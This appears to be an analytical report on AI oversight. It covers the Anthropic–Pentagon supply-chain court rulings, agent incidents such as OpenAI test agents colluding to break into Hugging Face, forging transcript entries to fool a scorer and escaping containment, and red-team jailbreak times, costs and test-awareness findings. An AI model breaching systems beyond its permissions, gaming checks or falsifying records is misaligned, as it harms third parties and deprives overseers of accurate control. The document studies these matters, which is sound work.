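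The Pentagon had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. Katsas connected the refusals to the contract, writing that a company "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training" might do so again in a system the military depended on.

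The majority's reading of "any person" is stronger than its reading of "manipulate". Every developer shapes what its model will and will not do, so under the majority's reading of "manipulate", any safeguard trained into a model could become a supply chain risk once it obstructs something the government wants. An agency head must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, but courts defer heavily to such findings in wartime. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* points out that the ruling may turn a tool against hostile or compromised suppliers into one used against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's requirements.

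Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made that objection in her dissent. A contractor in Anthropic's position, she wrote, must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought that Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company which openly builds safety restrictions into its product was a different matter. (The summary attached to one online docket of the D.C. Circuit case has her finding that Anthropic did meet the definition, which is hard to square with her own words and is probably a slip.)

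The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude. Lin said it was free to choose its suppliers, and Lawfare's analysis adds that a government needs no extraordinary powers "to break up with a vendor". But cancelling its own contract would not have removed Claude from the products that defense contractors had built with it. Section 4713 lets the Pentagon bar subcontractors as well, and someone who feared that Claude would fail in a crisis would want that power. That fear does not explain why the Pentagon also needed to forbid its contractors from all other business with Anthropic, an order that Lin found had no basis in the statute.

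### Retaliation or a refused contract term

The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. Officials had complained of the company's "arrogance", and the penalties went far beyond a lost contract. The government was also still discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas, which would be unusual if it suspected the company of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting stricter AI regulation.

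These findings are easier to reconcile than they look because the courts reviewed different acts. Lin reviewed an order to every federal agency and a ban on private dealings with Anthropic, and the Pentagon needed neither to choose its own software. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, where a refused contract term is an ordinary reason to choose another supplier. The January memorandum helps the Pentagon on this point because it imposed the same term on every AI supplier. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

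The two rulings are harder to reconcile on urgency. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a hearing before the government acted, and that the government had shown no urgency that would excuse skipping it. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied with prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. The six-month phase-out fits badly with a claim of emergency, as Anthropic pointed out, especially since the department forbade other contractors to use Claude in the meantime.

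The Pentagon may therefore bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for the department, while the rest of the federal government can still use it. Anthropic put the cost of the designation at billions of dollars in lost business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michael celebrated the ruling as proof that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

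The ruling may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (a rehearing en banc). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words indicate which threats it had in mind. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). This is surprising, because the majority's reading could reach any software company with a usage policy. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing likely because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the request was still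 pending when he wrote on 20 November.

### Who should set the limits

Neither court decided who should set limits on military AI. Lin decided that the government may not punish a company for its opinions and that § 3252 did not apply. The D.C. Circuit came closer to that question when it held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job, but it was interpreting powers that Congress gave him and can change.

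There is a good argument that Congress should set the limits. Thayer wants the terms of war to come from "those most accountable to the American people". That principle counts against letting Anthropic set them, but it also counts against leaving them to the Defense Secretary, who is unelected. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and Congress controls their budget. Anthropic's complaint about surveillance also supports giving Congress this role. If the law has fallen behind the technology, Congress should update it, since a clause in one supplier's contract is a poor substitute for legislation.

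A statute would also work better than a contract in some practical ways. It would bind every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid a limit by switching to a company that never asked for one. Officers would learn one public rule instead of each vendor's terms, and the rule would stay in force after a change of company management or presidential administration.

The obvious objection to legislating is that developers release new models every few months, so a definition of autonomous warfare could be out of date before it became law. Much military use is also secret, which makes it hard for legislators to know what they are regulating. Congress could partly address these problems by leaving technical detail out of the law. It could require that a weapon pass independent tests before a model may select targets, and name the official who must certify the results. On surveillance, Congress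 would have to decide for itself what is morally acceptable, and it might well permit things that Anthropic considers wrong. Anthropic could no longer say that the law had overlooked the question, though it could still decline to sell.

Where Congress has set no rule, whoever writes the contract sets it. Under the January memorandum, the Pentagon writes the contract, and its clause leaves every question to the law. This may be tolerable for autonomous weapons, since commanders have strong reasons of their own not to field a weapon that hits the wrong people. It seems much less safe for domestic surveillance, because people monitored with a model may never find out, and the agency that benefits has little reason to ask for a stricter law.

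## The view that no one dependably controls AI agents

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who may set the limits on an AI system. People who hold a third view doubt that the winner gains much control over agents, because agents do not reliably stay within limits, whoever sets them. They can accept that agents do what people want most of the time, but they argue that nobody can count on it and that the people in charge may learn of a failure only after it has done harm.

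### Warnings from the people who build the systems

Many people who hold this view work for the companies that make the agents. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

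The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), which suggests that they don't think it has a good way to do that now. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. A single company can pause its own training, but the signatories were worried about all the companies together. OpenAI endorsed the effort and said, in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that development may at some point become so fast that the world will need to pace it.

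A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its agents were responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Dario Amodei of Anthropic followed on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that developers coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. According to NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years*, he also wants agreements with China. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for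 others. That proposal implies that Amodei does not think a developer's own account of its systems is enough.

The most detailed argument for this view is in GovAI's paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (28 September). Its authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity.

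Proponents of this view start with how much AI research AI systems already do. Anthropic reported that in August its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The figure is rough because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. Since a company can run many copies of an AI system at once, full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. These systems would help build better successors, speeding up the work again, and years of progress might then take months or less.

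People supervise research by reading results, questioning them and deciding what to try next. If millions of automated researchers worked at high speed, the authors warn, humans might have little or no oversight of the research, and the resulting systems might permanently escape human control. They want governments to place auditors in the companies, consider a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, and build the means to shut down high-stakes experiments. According to InfoCom, they acknowledge that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent such rapid growth.

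The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, gave a similar warning in September. According to NDTV, the institute considers human control meaningful only when decision-makers can assess the evidence, challenge the options and enforce an alternative. An official with ten minutes to judge a plan that would take a month to understand has the authority to reject it but no good basis for doing so.

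Some of these warnings deserve extra weight because they come from developers, who know a lot about how their systems fail and embarrass themselves by admitting that they may not be able to control them. But large developers may also gain from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes Anthropic's warning seriously but objects to using it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence than the warnings because outsiders have been able to check at least some of the facts.

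### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from each other and from the internet. The prototype did most of the resulting damage.

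No model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began to look for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the result for METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

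In their written reasoning, the agents repeatedly mentioned an automated scorer that would check whether an agent had obtained its answer in the intended way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

A clearer instruction would probably not have prevented the attack. In their reasoning, the agents described the activity as out of scope and unethical, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined in. Some also took steps likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

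OpenAI had received several warnings. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team had noticed some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but decided they did not need to stop the run. Another alert came on 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and repaired the weaknesses it had found. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

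Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Part of the organisation saw that agents were communicating with each other, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July how significant this was.

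Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own. It cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the breach three days later without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about other activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents. On 20 July the two companies found they had been investigating the same stolen credentials.

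OpenAI owned the agents and had full authority over them, but it did not stop the attack. A large share of the runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI also took longer than one might expect to stop the model completely. It blocked the test on 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. They then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

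The agents also interfered with the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the false entries they saw were small tests meant to deceive the automated scorer rather than people, though they could not rule out having missed better forgeries. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries, which were in transcripts OpenAI supplied, though OpenAI may have meant different logs. The disagreement matters because supervisors who review logs afterward rely on them being accurate.

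The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they would cover and could remove non-public information from their report. They had no access to the main model and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, though they called those agents unreliable. Still, they received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, so their finding that agents cooperated on a large scale seems secure, even if the exact numbers are not.

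### Months without notice

Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's have broken into other people's systems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. One of them, Mythos 5, released malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Models from Google and Meta also went beyond what they were authorized to do in tests run by the security company Irregular. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

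Governments have been among the victims. TVN24's *Eksperci AI ostrzegają przed "eksplozją inteligencji". Apel do rządów* reports that an OpenAI model under development broke into an Australian health system website and the websites of several US agencies. The Australian site, a portal of the public health insurance scheme Medicare, was broken into on 18 June, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September.

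| Incident in 2026 | When the agents acted | Who noticed, and after how long | Who could stop it | When those affected learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July at the latest | Anthropic, by stopping the models; each organisation, on its own systems | Anthropic made it public on 30 July, at least three months after the first case |
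| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 10 September at the latest | OpenAI, by stopping the agent; the portal's operators, by blocking it | 10 September, after 84 days |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 10 to 13 July | Hugging Face, within three days; OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July | OpenAI, by stopping the agents; Hugging Face, on its own systems | Hugging Face saw the attack itself and learned its source on 20 July |
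| OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | 20 September | OpenAI's monitors, within 15 minutes | OpenAI | OpenAI published an account by 25 September |

In each case the developer had the means to stop its agents, but except in September it did not learn soon enough that there was something to stop. The victims were worse off, because they could not know that a stranger's test had reached their systems. An organisation that hears about a break-in the same day can change its passwords and check what the intruder touched, but after 84 days it may no longer have the records to check.

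The September case counts in the developers' favour, since OpenAI's rebuilt monitoring cut the time taken to notice an agent on the internet from days to minutes. But one fast detection doesn't show how many other events the new monitors miss.

Nobody knows the total number of incidents. TVN24, citing Axios, reports that experts at OpenAI and Anthropic are examining "tens of thousands" of cases in which the companies' systems took "problematic" actions. The public cases therefore appear to be a small selection. "Problematic" could cover anything from a serious break-in to an agent looking up an answer it was supposed to work out, so the count is a poor measure of danger.

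### How often agents overstep

A list of incidents is not enough to estimate how likely an agent is to take unsanctioned actions, because nobody publishes a list of the occasions when agents took none. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, help because they count both. In July 2026 the institute carried out 122 runs in which agents had internet access and the developer's protective classifiers (its filters) were off. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of the runs.

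About 8% of the runs therefore included at least one such action. There were so few runs that, even if they are a fair sample, the true rate could be anywhere between roughly 4% and 14%. Runs with any such actions averaged nearly two, so an agent that overstepped once was fairly likely to do so again.

The Institute tested the model with the classifiers off, removing one of the protections a customer would normally have. Its figure therefore measures what the model tends to do, not how often a commercial product misbehaves. Still, agents overstepped in this government body's tests too, so the problem is not peculiar to OpenAI's test setup.

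Even a low rate of unsanctioned actions can produce many failures when a company runs many agents. At 8%, about 800 of ten thousand runs would include an unsanctioned action. If further protections made such actions a hundred times rarer, about eight runs would still include one. Whether eight is tolerable depends on what the agents can reach. An agent that opens the wrong folder on a test machine does no harm, but Hugging Face had to rebuild trust in its own systems after a single test at another company.

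### The case for ordinary engineering

Many engineers see familiar mistakes in the same incidents. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the thinking behind this reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), before any of these incidents took place. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people learned to manage them. They think AI can do harm and calls for the kind of work that has made other powerful technologies acceptably safe.

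Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. Even a very capable system can affect only what it can reach, and people decide how much that is. They therefore do not want safety to depend on a model always behaving well. Engineers can give a system the fewest permissions it needs, monitor and audit it, and add devices that shut it off when something goes wrong. Companies have a motive to do this because an uncontrollable system is usually bad for business, and Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation should strengthen that motive.

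Nearly everything that went wrong in July fits this account. OpenAI had switched off its production protections to measure the models' full abilities, and had unintentionally given the agents impossible tasks. Staff saw an alert and let the run continue. These failures can be explained without a new theory of runaway machines, and a security consultant could have objected to most of them in advance. Anthropic, too, attributed its three breaches to misconfigured tests.

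OpenAI also has figures to support the reply. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises systems it has no permission to access. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI then ran records of the incident through its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI was testing its own product, and it designed the tests after it knew what had gone wrong. But the measured drop is so large that the figures would have to be badly wrong for the safeguards to make no difference.

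Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack on the company, also told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. Hugging Face contained the attack with its own defences before it knew that the intruder was an experiment at another company. If ordinary defences could contain about 700 cooperating agents, better ones may do so sooner.

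The reply is less convincing about the isolation of the agents. OpenAI had switched off the filters and was relying on the barrier around the test, which was still in place. The agents got through that barrier by finding previously unknown flaws. The repairs of early July lasted about a day. Engineers are good at closing known gaps, but they are in a weaker position when the system behind the barrier can search for new ones faster than they can, with thousands of copies searching at once.

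Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that one barrier was never enough. OpenAI now says the same, and has added independent layers so that an agent must defeat several at once. This is standard security practice and may well work. Some agents still reached the live internet, however, in the break-out drill that OpenAI held during its autumn pause. Drills are meant to find such weaknesses, but this one also showed that the July repairs and the first improvements after them had not been enough.

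Training can also make agents harder to control. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the research prototype, the model increasingly probed parts of its environment that it had no legitimate reason to access. This probing sometimes solved a task, and the training process rewarded the success, which strengthened the habit. Engineers can contain such a habit by configuring the environment properly, but it stays in the model's weights when the model is moved to a setting with weaker containment.

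The normal-technology reply therefore works well against the claim that these incidents show machines beyond anyone's control, but less well against the more modest claim that nobody has dependable control yet. Aviation and medicine became safe through ordinary engineering, but only after many years and accidents, and for much of that time a sensible passenger would not have called aircraft dependable. Developers release new AI models every few months, and the disagreement is largely about whether engineers can learn that fast. It would change completely if the automation that Hinton and his co-authors describe took hold.

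### Telling a bad setting from a loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, defines "loss of control" more precisely by grading incidents on how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. From mildest to most serious, the grades are deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face was near the bottom of this scale, since the damage was limited and the agents were gone within days.

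The scale measures outcomes, but the dispute is about causes. The size of an incident doesn't show whether it came from a wrong setting or from a problem that no setting can fix. The simplest way to find out is to correct the setting and run the test again. If the configuration was at fault, agents should stay inside the repaired environment, and so should later, more capable models. If each new model escapes an environment that held the last one, it would be misleading to keep blaming the configuration. The evidence so far is mixed. The July repairs failed almost at once, and the autumn repairs have not been in place long.

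Evidence from normal commercial use would be especially valuable because the known incidents appear to have come from tests and research, where protections are often weaker. If an independent body counted unsanctioned actions across millions of ordinary customer tasks, with every protection on, and found almost none that mattered, the case that what happened in July was a testing accident would be very strong. A single serious break-in by a properly protected commercial agent would greatly weaken that case.

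Impossible tasks deserve separate study. Only 22% of the ExploitGym tasks have never been solved by any model, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI could remove such tasks from its tests, which might eliminate much of the bad behaviour there, but customers can't avoid them because they often don't know that a request is impossible. An official may tell an agent to retrieve a file that a colleague deleted last year, or to finish a form on a website that is down. Agents are not ready for office work if they can be trusted only with tasks that have a solution.

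It also matters whether agents hide what they do from people. In July they usually wrote down their plans plainly, including plans to deceive the scorer, and OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. This is reassuring because a monitor that reads such reasoning can raise the alarm early. Better alerts would help much less if agents began to conceal their intentions from their supervisors, or did the same things without writing their intentions down. Either change would be good evidence of a failure of control, even if the harm in that case was trivial.

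Someone also has to establish what caused the behaviour. If OpenAI trained a similar model without rewarding forbidden shortcuts, and its agents then gave up on impossible tasks, the cause would be a training mistake that developers know how to correct. If the behaviour came back anyway, the company would be selling a model with a tendency it could restrain but not remove. METR has asked developers to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, or at least review the findings. METR's own inquiry into the July attack did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

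## How long safeguards hold against skilled testers

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no human attacker directing them. Safeguards also have to hold against people who set out to misuse a model and keep trying after it refuses. Red teams play the part of those people. Readers need to know what a red team was trying to do, what help it had and how long it worked before they can conclude from its success that the developer has no control, or from its failure that the model is secure.

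### How a red-team test works

Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), looks for universal bypasses. As he explains in *State of Jailbreaks*, these keep a model giving accurate, harmful help over the many exchanges a dangerous project requires. Getting a model to make one offensive remark is easy and matters little.

The developer decides how much access the testers get. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some protections and enforcement so that the testers could probe one part at a time. Outsiders get none of this help, so they would probably need longer than AISI's testers to find the same weakness.

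Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful bypass. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI risks, calls a bypass universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). AISI looks for bypasses that make a model give forbidden information with roughly the accuracy of a similar model that has no safeguards. An easier standard produces shorter times, so results from different testers are hard to compare.

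After a test finds a weakness, the developer tries to repair it and reports back, Davies told The New York Times (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). AISI has no regulatory power, so it relies on the company to do this. A proper retest repeats the old attack and gives testers time to look for new ones, because a repair can stop one attack but not a close variant. With Astra, OpenAI checked that the model resisted every bypass from earlier rounds and began a new round with its latest automated attackers.

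### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that AISI's red team found a universal bypass in every system whose safeguards it tested.

The best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the older one, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public weakness, and the attack worked on 98% of requests for help with biological misuse. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new attack, which worked on 89%. The UK government described the increase in time as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

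Two tests are not enough to support that description. AISI does not name the developers, and its other comparisons show that two recent models from different companies can differ tenfold, so some of the gap may come from who built each system. The ten minutes also partly reflect a failure to fix a known weakness, which is weak evidence of how well the older system would have resisted a new attack.

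AISI's other comparisons show how much depends on the model and the request:

| What AISI compared | Faster bypass | Slower bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Two recent models from different developers, biological requests | 30 minutes | About ten times as long |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes for a non-biological request | 5 hours for biological requests |
| Open-weight and well-defended hosted models | 20 minutes for open-weight | 5 hours for hosted |

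The middle row shows that a developer can protect one subject well and leave another exposed in the same product. Some monitoring programs cover only one kind of misuse. AISI also thinks developers can safeguard a subject more easily when it has few innocent uses, because refusals then block little legitimate use. Hacking is difficult to safeguard because people who defend computers need much of the same knowledge as people who attack them.

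More capable models don't necessarily have safeguards that are harder to bypass. In a public attack competition, capability explained less than 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort and money developers put into their defences. This supports the view that developers have control, since they can evidently make their models harder to misuse, but it also means a careless developer's models will stay easy to bypass.

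Safeguards on open-weight models last the shortest time, because anyone with a copy can cheaply remove them. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI found that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins, though further training might undo it.

Open-weight models also limit how long a hosted model's safeguards can keep a capability out of reach. In July, AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. With that gap, even a perfect safeguard on a hosted model would give defenders only about half a year before an open-weight model could hack about as well.

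### Newer tests, in hours and in dollars

Testers have also become faster. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal bypasses even against the best-defended systems. In May, The New York Times reported that Davies's team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT.

The six-hour and seven-hour results come from tests on different subjects, so the shorter time doesn't necessarily mean that safeguards have weakened. The seven-hour test covered biology, one of the most heavily defended areas, while the six-hour test covered hacking. In 2025, one model's safeguards held for five hours in biology but only ten minutes on another subject. If six hours is now typical for hacking, developers have probably made real progress there.

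In July, FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four models and estimated what an attacker using its automated toolkit would spend to find a universal bypass. The estimate for xAI's Grok 4.5 was $58 for a bypass that worked in every domain tested, and $24 for one that worked for hacking alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a universal bypass cost less than $300. The testers found no universal bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

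The last figure is the price of finding a bypass with that toolkit, and an expert may have a cheaper way. Apart from its senior leaders, AISI pays its staff at most about $195,000 a year, so six hours of one researcher's time costs less than $700. Even if four researchers worked on ChatGPT throughout, their pay came to less than $3,000. This estimate excludes computing costs and years of practice, and the researchers attacked an earlier model than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, FAR.AI says that its headline prices assume a low-effort attacker, and that for some models expertise multiplied the number of universal bypasses about tenfold.

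The four figures are most useful for comparing developers. If Claude refuses someone, they can try Grok, so Anthropic may control the use of its own model fairly well and still have little influence over whether a determined person gets dangerous help.

### What a number of hours implies

A simple formula shows how to interpret these times. Suppose a team is equally likely to find a bypass in every hour of work, and let λ be the average number it finds per hour. To finish T hours with nothing, the team must fail in every short slice of that time. Multiplying the chances of failure in all the slices gives e^(−λT), so the chance of at least one bypass by hour T is:

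1 − e^(−λT)

If a team finds one bypass every seven hours on average, λ is 1/7 per hour. The team then has a 63% chance of finding one within seven hours and a 95% chance within 21, so 37% of teams would take longer than the average.

One test gives only a very rough estimate of λ. If a single team succeeds after seven hours, the 95% interval for the true average runs from about two hours to about 280. AISI's 40-fold comparison has the same weakness if AISI tested each system only once. If the two systems were equally hard to bypass, the second would take at least 40 times as long by chance in about one pair of tests out of 41. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the true ratio could be anywhere from barely above one to more than a thousand.

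Failed tests are even easier to over-interpret. Suppose a team works for 3,000 hours and finds no bypass. The true rate could still be above zero, because the team may have been unlucky. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a team would find nothing only 5% of the time. Solving e^(−3,000λ) = 0.05, where λ is the number of bypasses found per hour, gives a λ of about 0.001, or one bypass per 1,000 hours. At that rate, an equally skilled team with another 3,000 hours would have a 95% chance of finding one (1 − e^(−3)).

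The second team's real chance may be much lower. It would be 26% if the true rate were one bypass per 10,000 hours, and zero if no bypass existed. It can take a team only ten minutes to show that a safeguard is weak, but ruling out the worse possibilities takes far longer. To bring the second team's maximum chance down to 5%, the first team would have to work for about 175,000 hours without finding a bypass, roughly a century of full-time work for one person.

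The calculation assumes, among other things, that testers succeed at a constant rate. In practice, they speed up as they learn or slow down as they run out of good ideas. Once somebody publishes an attack, everyone else can succeed almost immediately.

The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. Developers release new models and repair weaknesses, and a good repair can block a whole family of attacks. They also add features, which can create weaknesses that nobody has tested for. If testers found no weaknesses in last month's version, that result may not apply to this month's.

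Attackers may differ from the testers in skill, access and number. A hundred people who each spend 30 hours put in 3,000 hours, and a popular service could face that many hours of attacks in a day. A hostile state could put in far more. But if the attackers all try the same ideas, the total overstates how much they have tried. Hours are an even poorer measure when attacks are automated, because a program can try thousands of approaches unattended.

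Finally, the formula treats every attack as a success or a failure. A method that works on 70% of harmful requests fails FAR.AI's test but would probably satisfy an attacker.

Counting attempts avoids some of these problems. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model passes a series of attacks only if it gives no harmful help in any of them, which is a stricter measure than an average. OpenAI also tested whether instructions hidden in web pages or files could redirect an agent, and Astra resisted 99.79% of those attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists an attack once will often resist it again. The security company Gray Swan therefore measured repeated attacks directly, and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts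 per scenario would succeed against Astra, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From a bypass to a harm

A developer may still detect and stop an attacker who has bypassed the limits on a model. In addition to the model's refusals, OpenAI uses automated classifiers, searches for misuse afterward, and acts against the people responsible. For accounts it considers risky, its monitors review several conversations together.

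Red-team tests often leave out these defences. OpenAI's bypass tests for Astra targeted the model without its production safeguards, and OpenAI suspended some enforcement during AISI's tests. A real attacker who experiments for seven hours sends many forbidden requests from an account that the developer can close.

The formula can show how much closing accounts might help. Suppose an attacker needs seven hours on average, and the developer closes suspicious accounts after two hours on average (an invented figure). If both happen at constant rates, the attacker succeeds before the account is closed 22% of the time. With five accounts used one after another, the chance rises to 71%. Closing accounts is therefore much more useful when developers also make it hard to open new ones.

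An attacker also needs enough skill to use the answer. AISI warns that a model's willingness to answer may not indicate the risk, because the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. But models are reducing the skill required. In one AISI study, people without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure with a frontier model as with the internet alone. They would still need materials and a laboratory to carry it out, and other people could notice them getting or using these. Hacking takes fewer steps, because the model can write working attack code or carry out the attack itself. A six-hour bypass for hacking may therefore lead to harm sooner than a seven-hour bypass for biology, even though the worst biological outcomes would be far more serious.

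### When a model recognises a test

Red teams also test what a model can do and whether it misbehaves when nobody is attacking it. The results are less reliable if the model detects that it is being tested. It might behave well only during the test, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which is called sandbagging. It might also misbehave because it treats the test as having no real consequences.

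When AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its tests for the 2025 report, it found no model stating that it intended to underperform. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, as well as one of its human operators, despite the testers' initial countermeasures.

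Recognition of tests was common by September. Apollo Research spent three days testing a nearly final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. In 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that, given how often Astra recognised testing and how little time Apollo had, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's real tendencies.

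In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Even if Astra recognised half of its runs as tests and falsified no data in them, its rate in the other half would be 0.34%, still far below Sol's. The test recognition that Astra puts in writing therefore cannot explain much of the difference between the two models.

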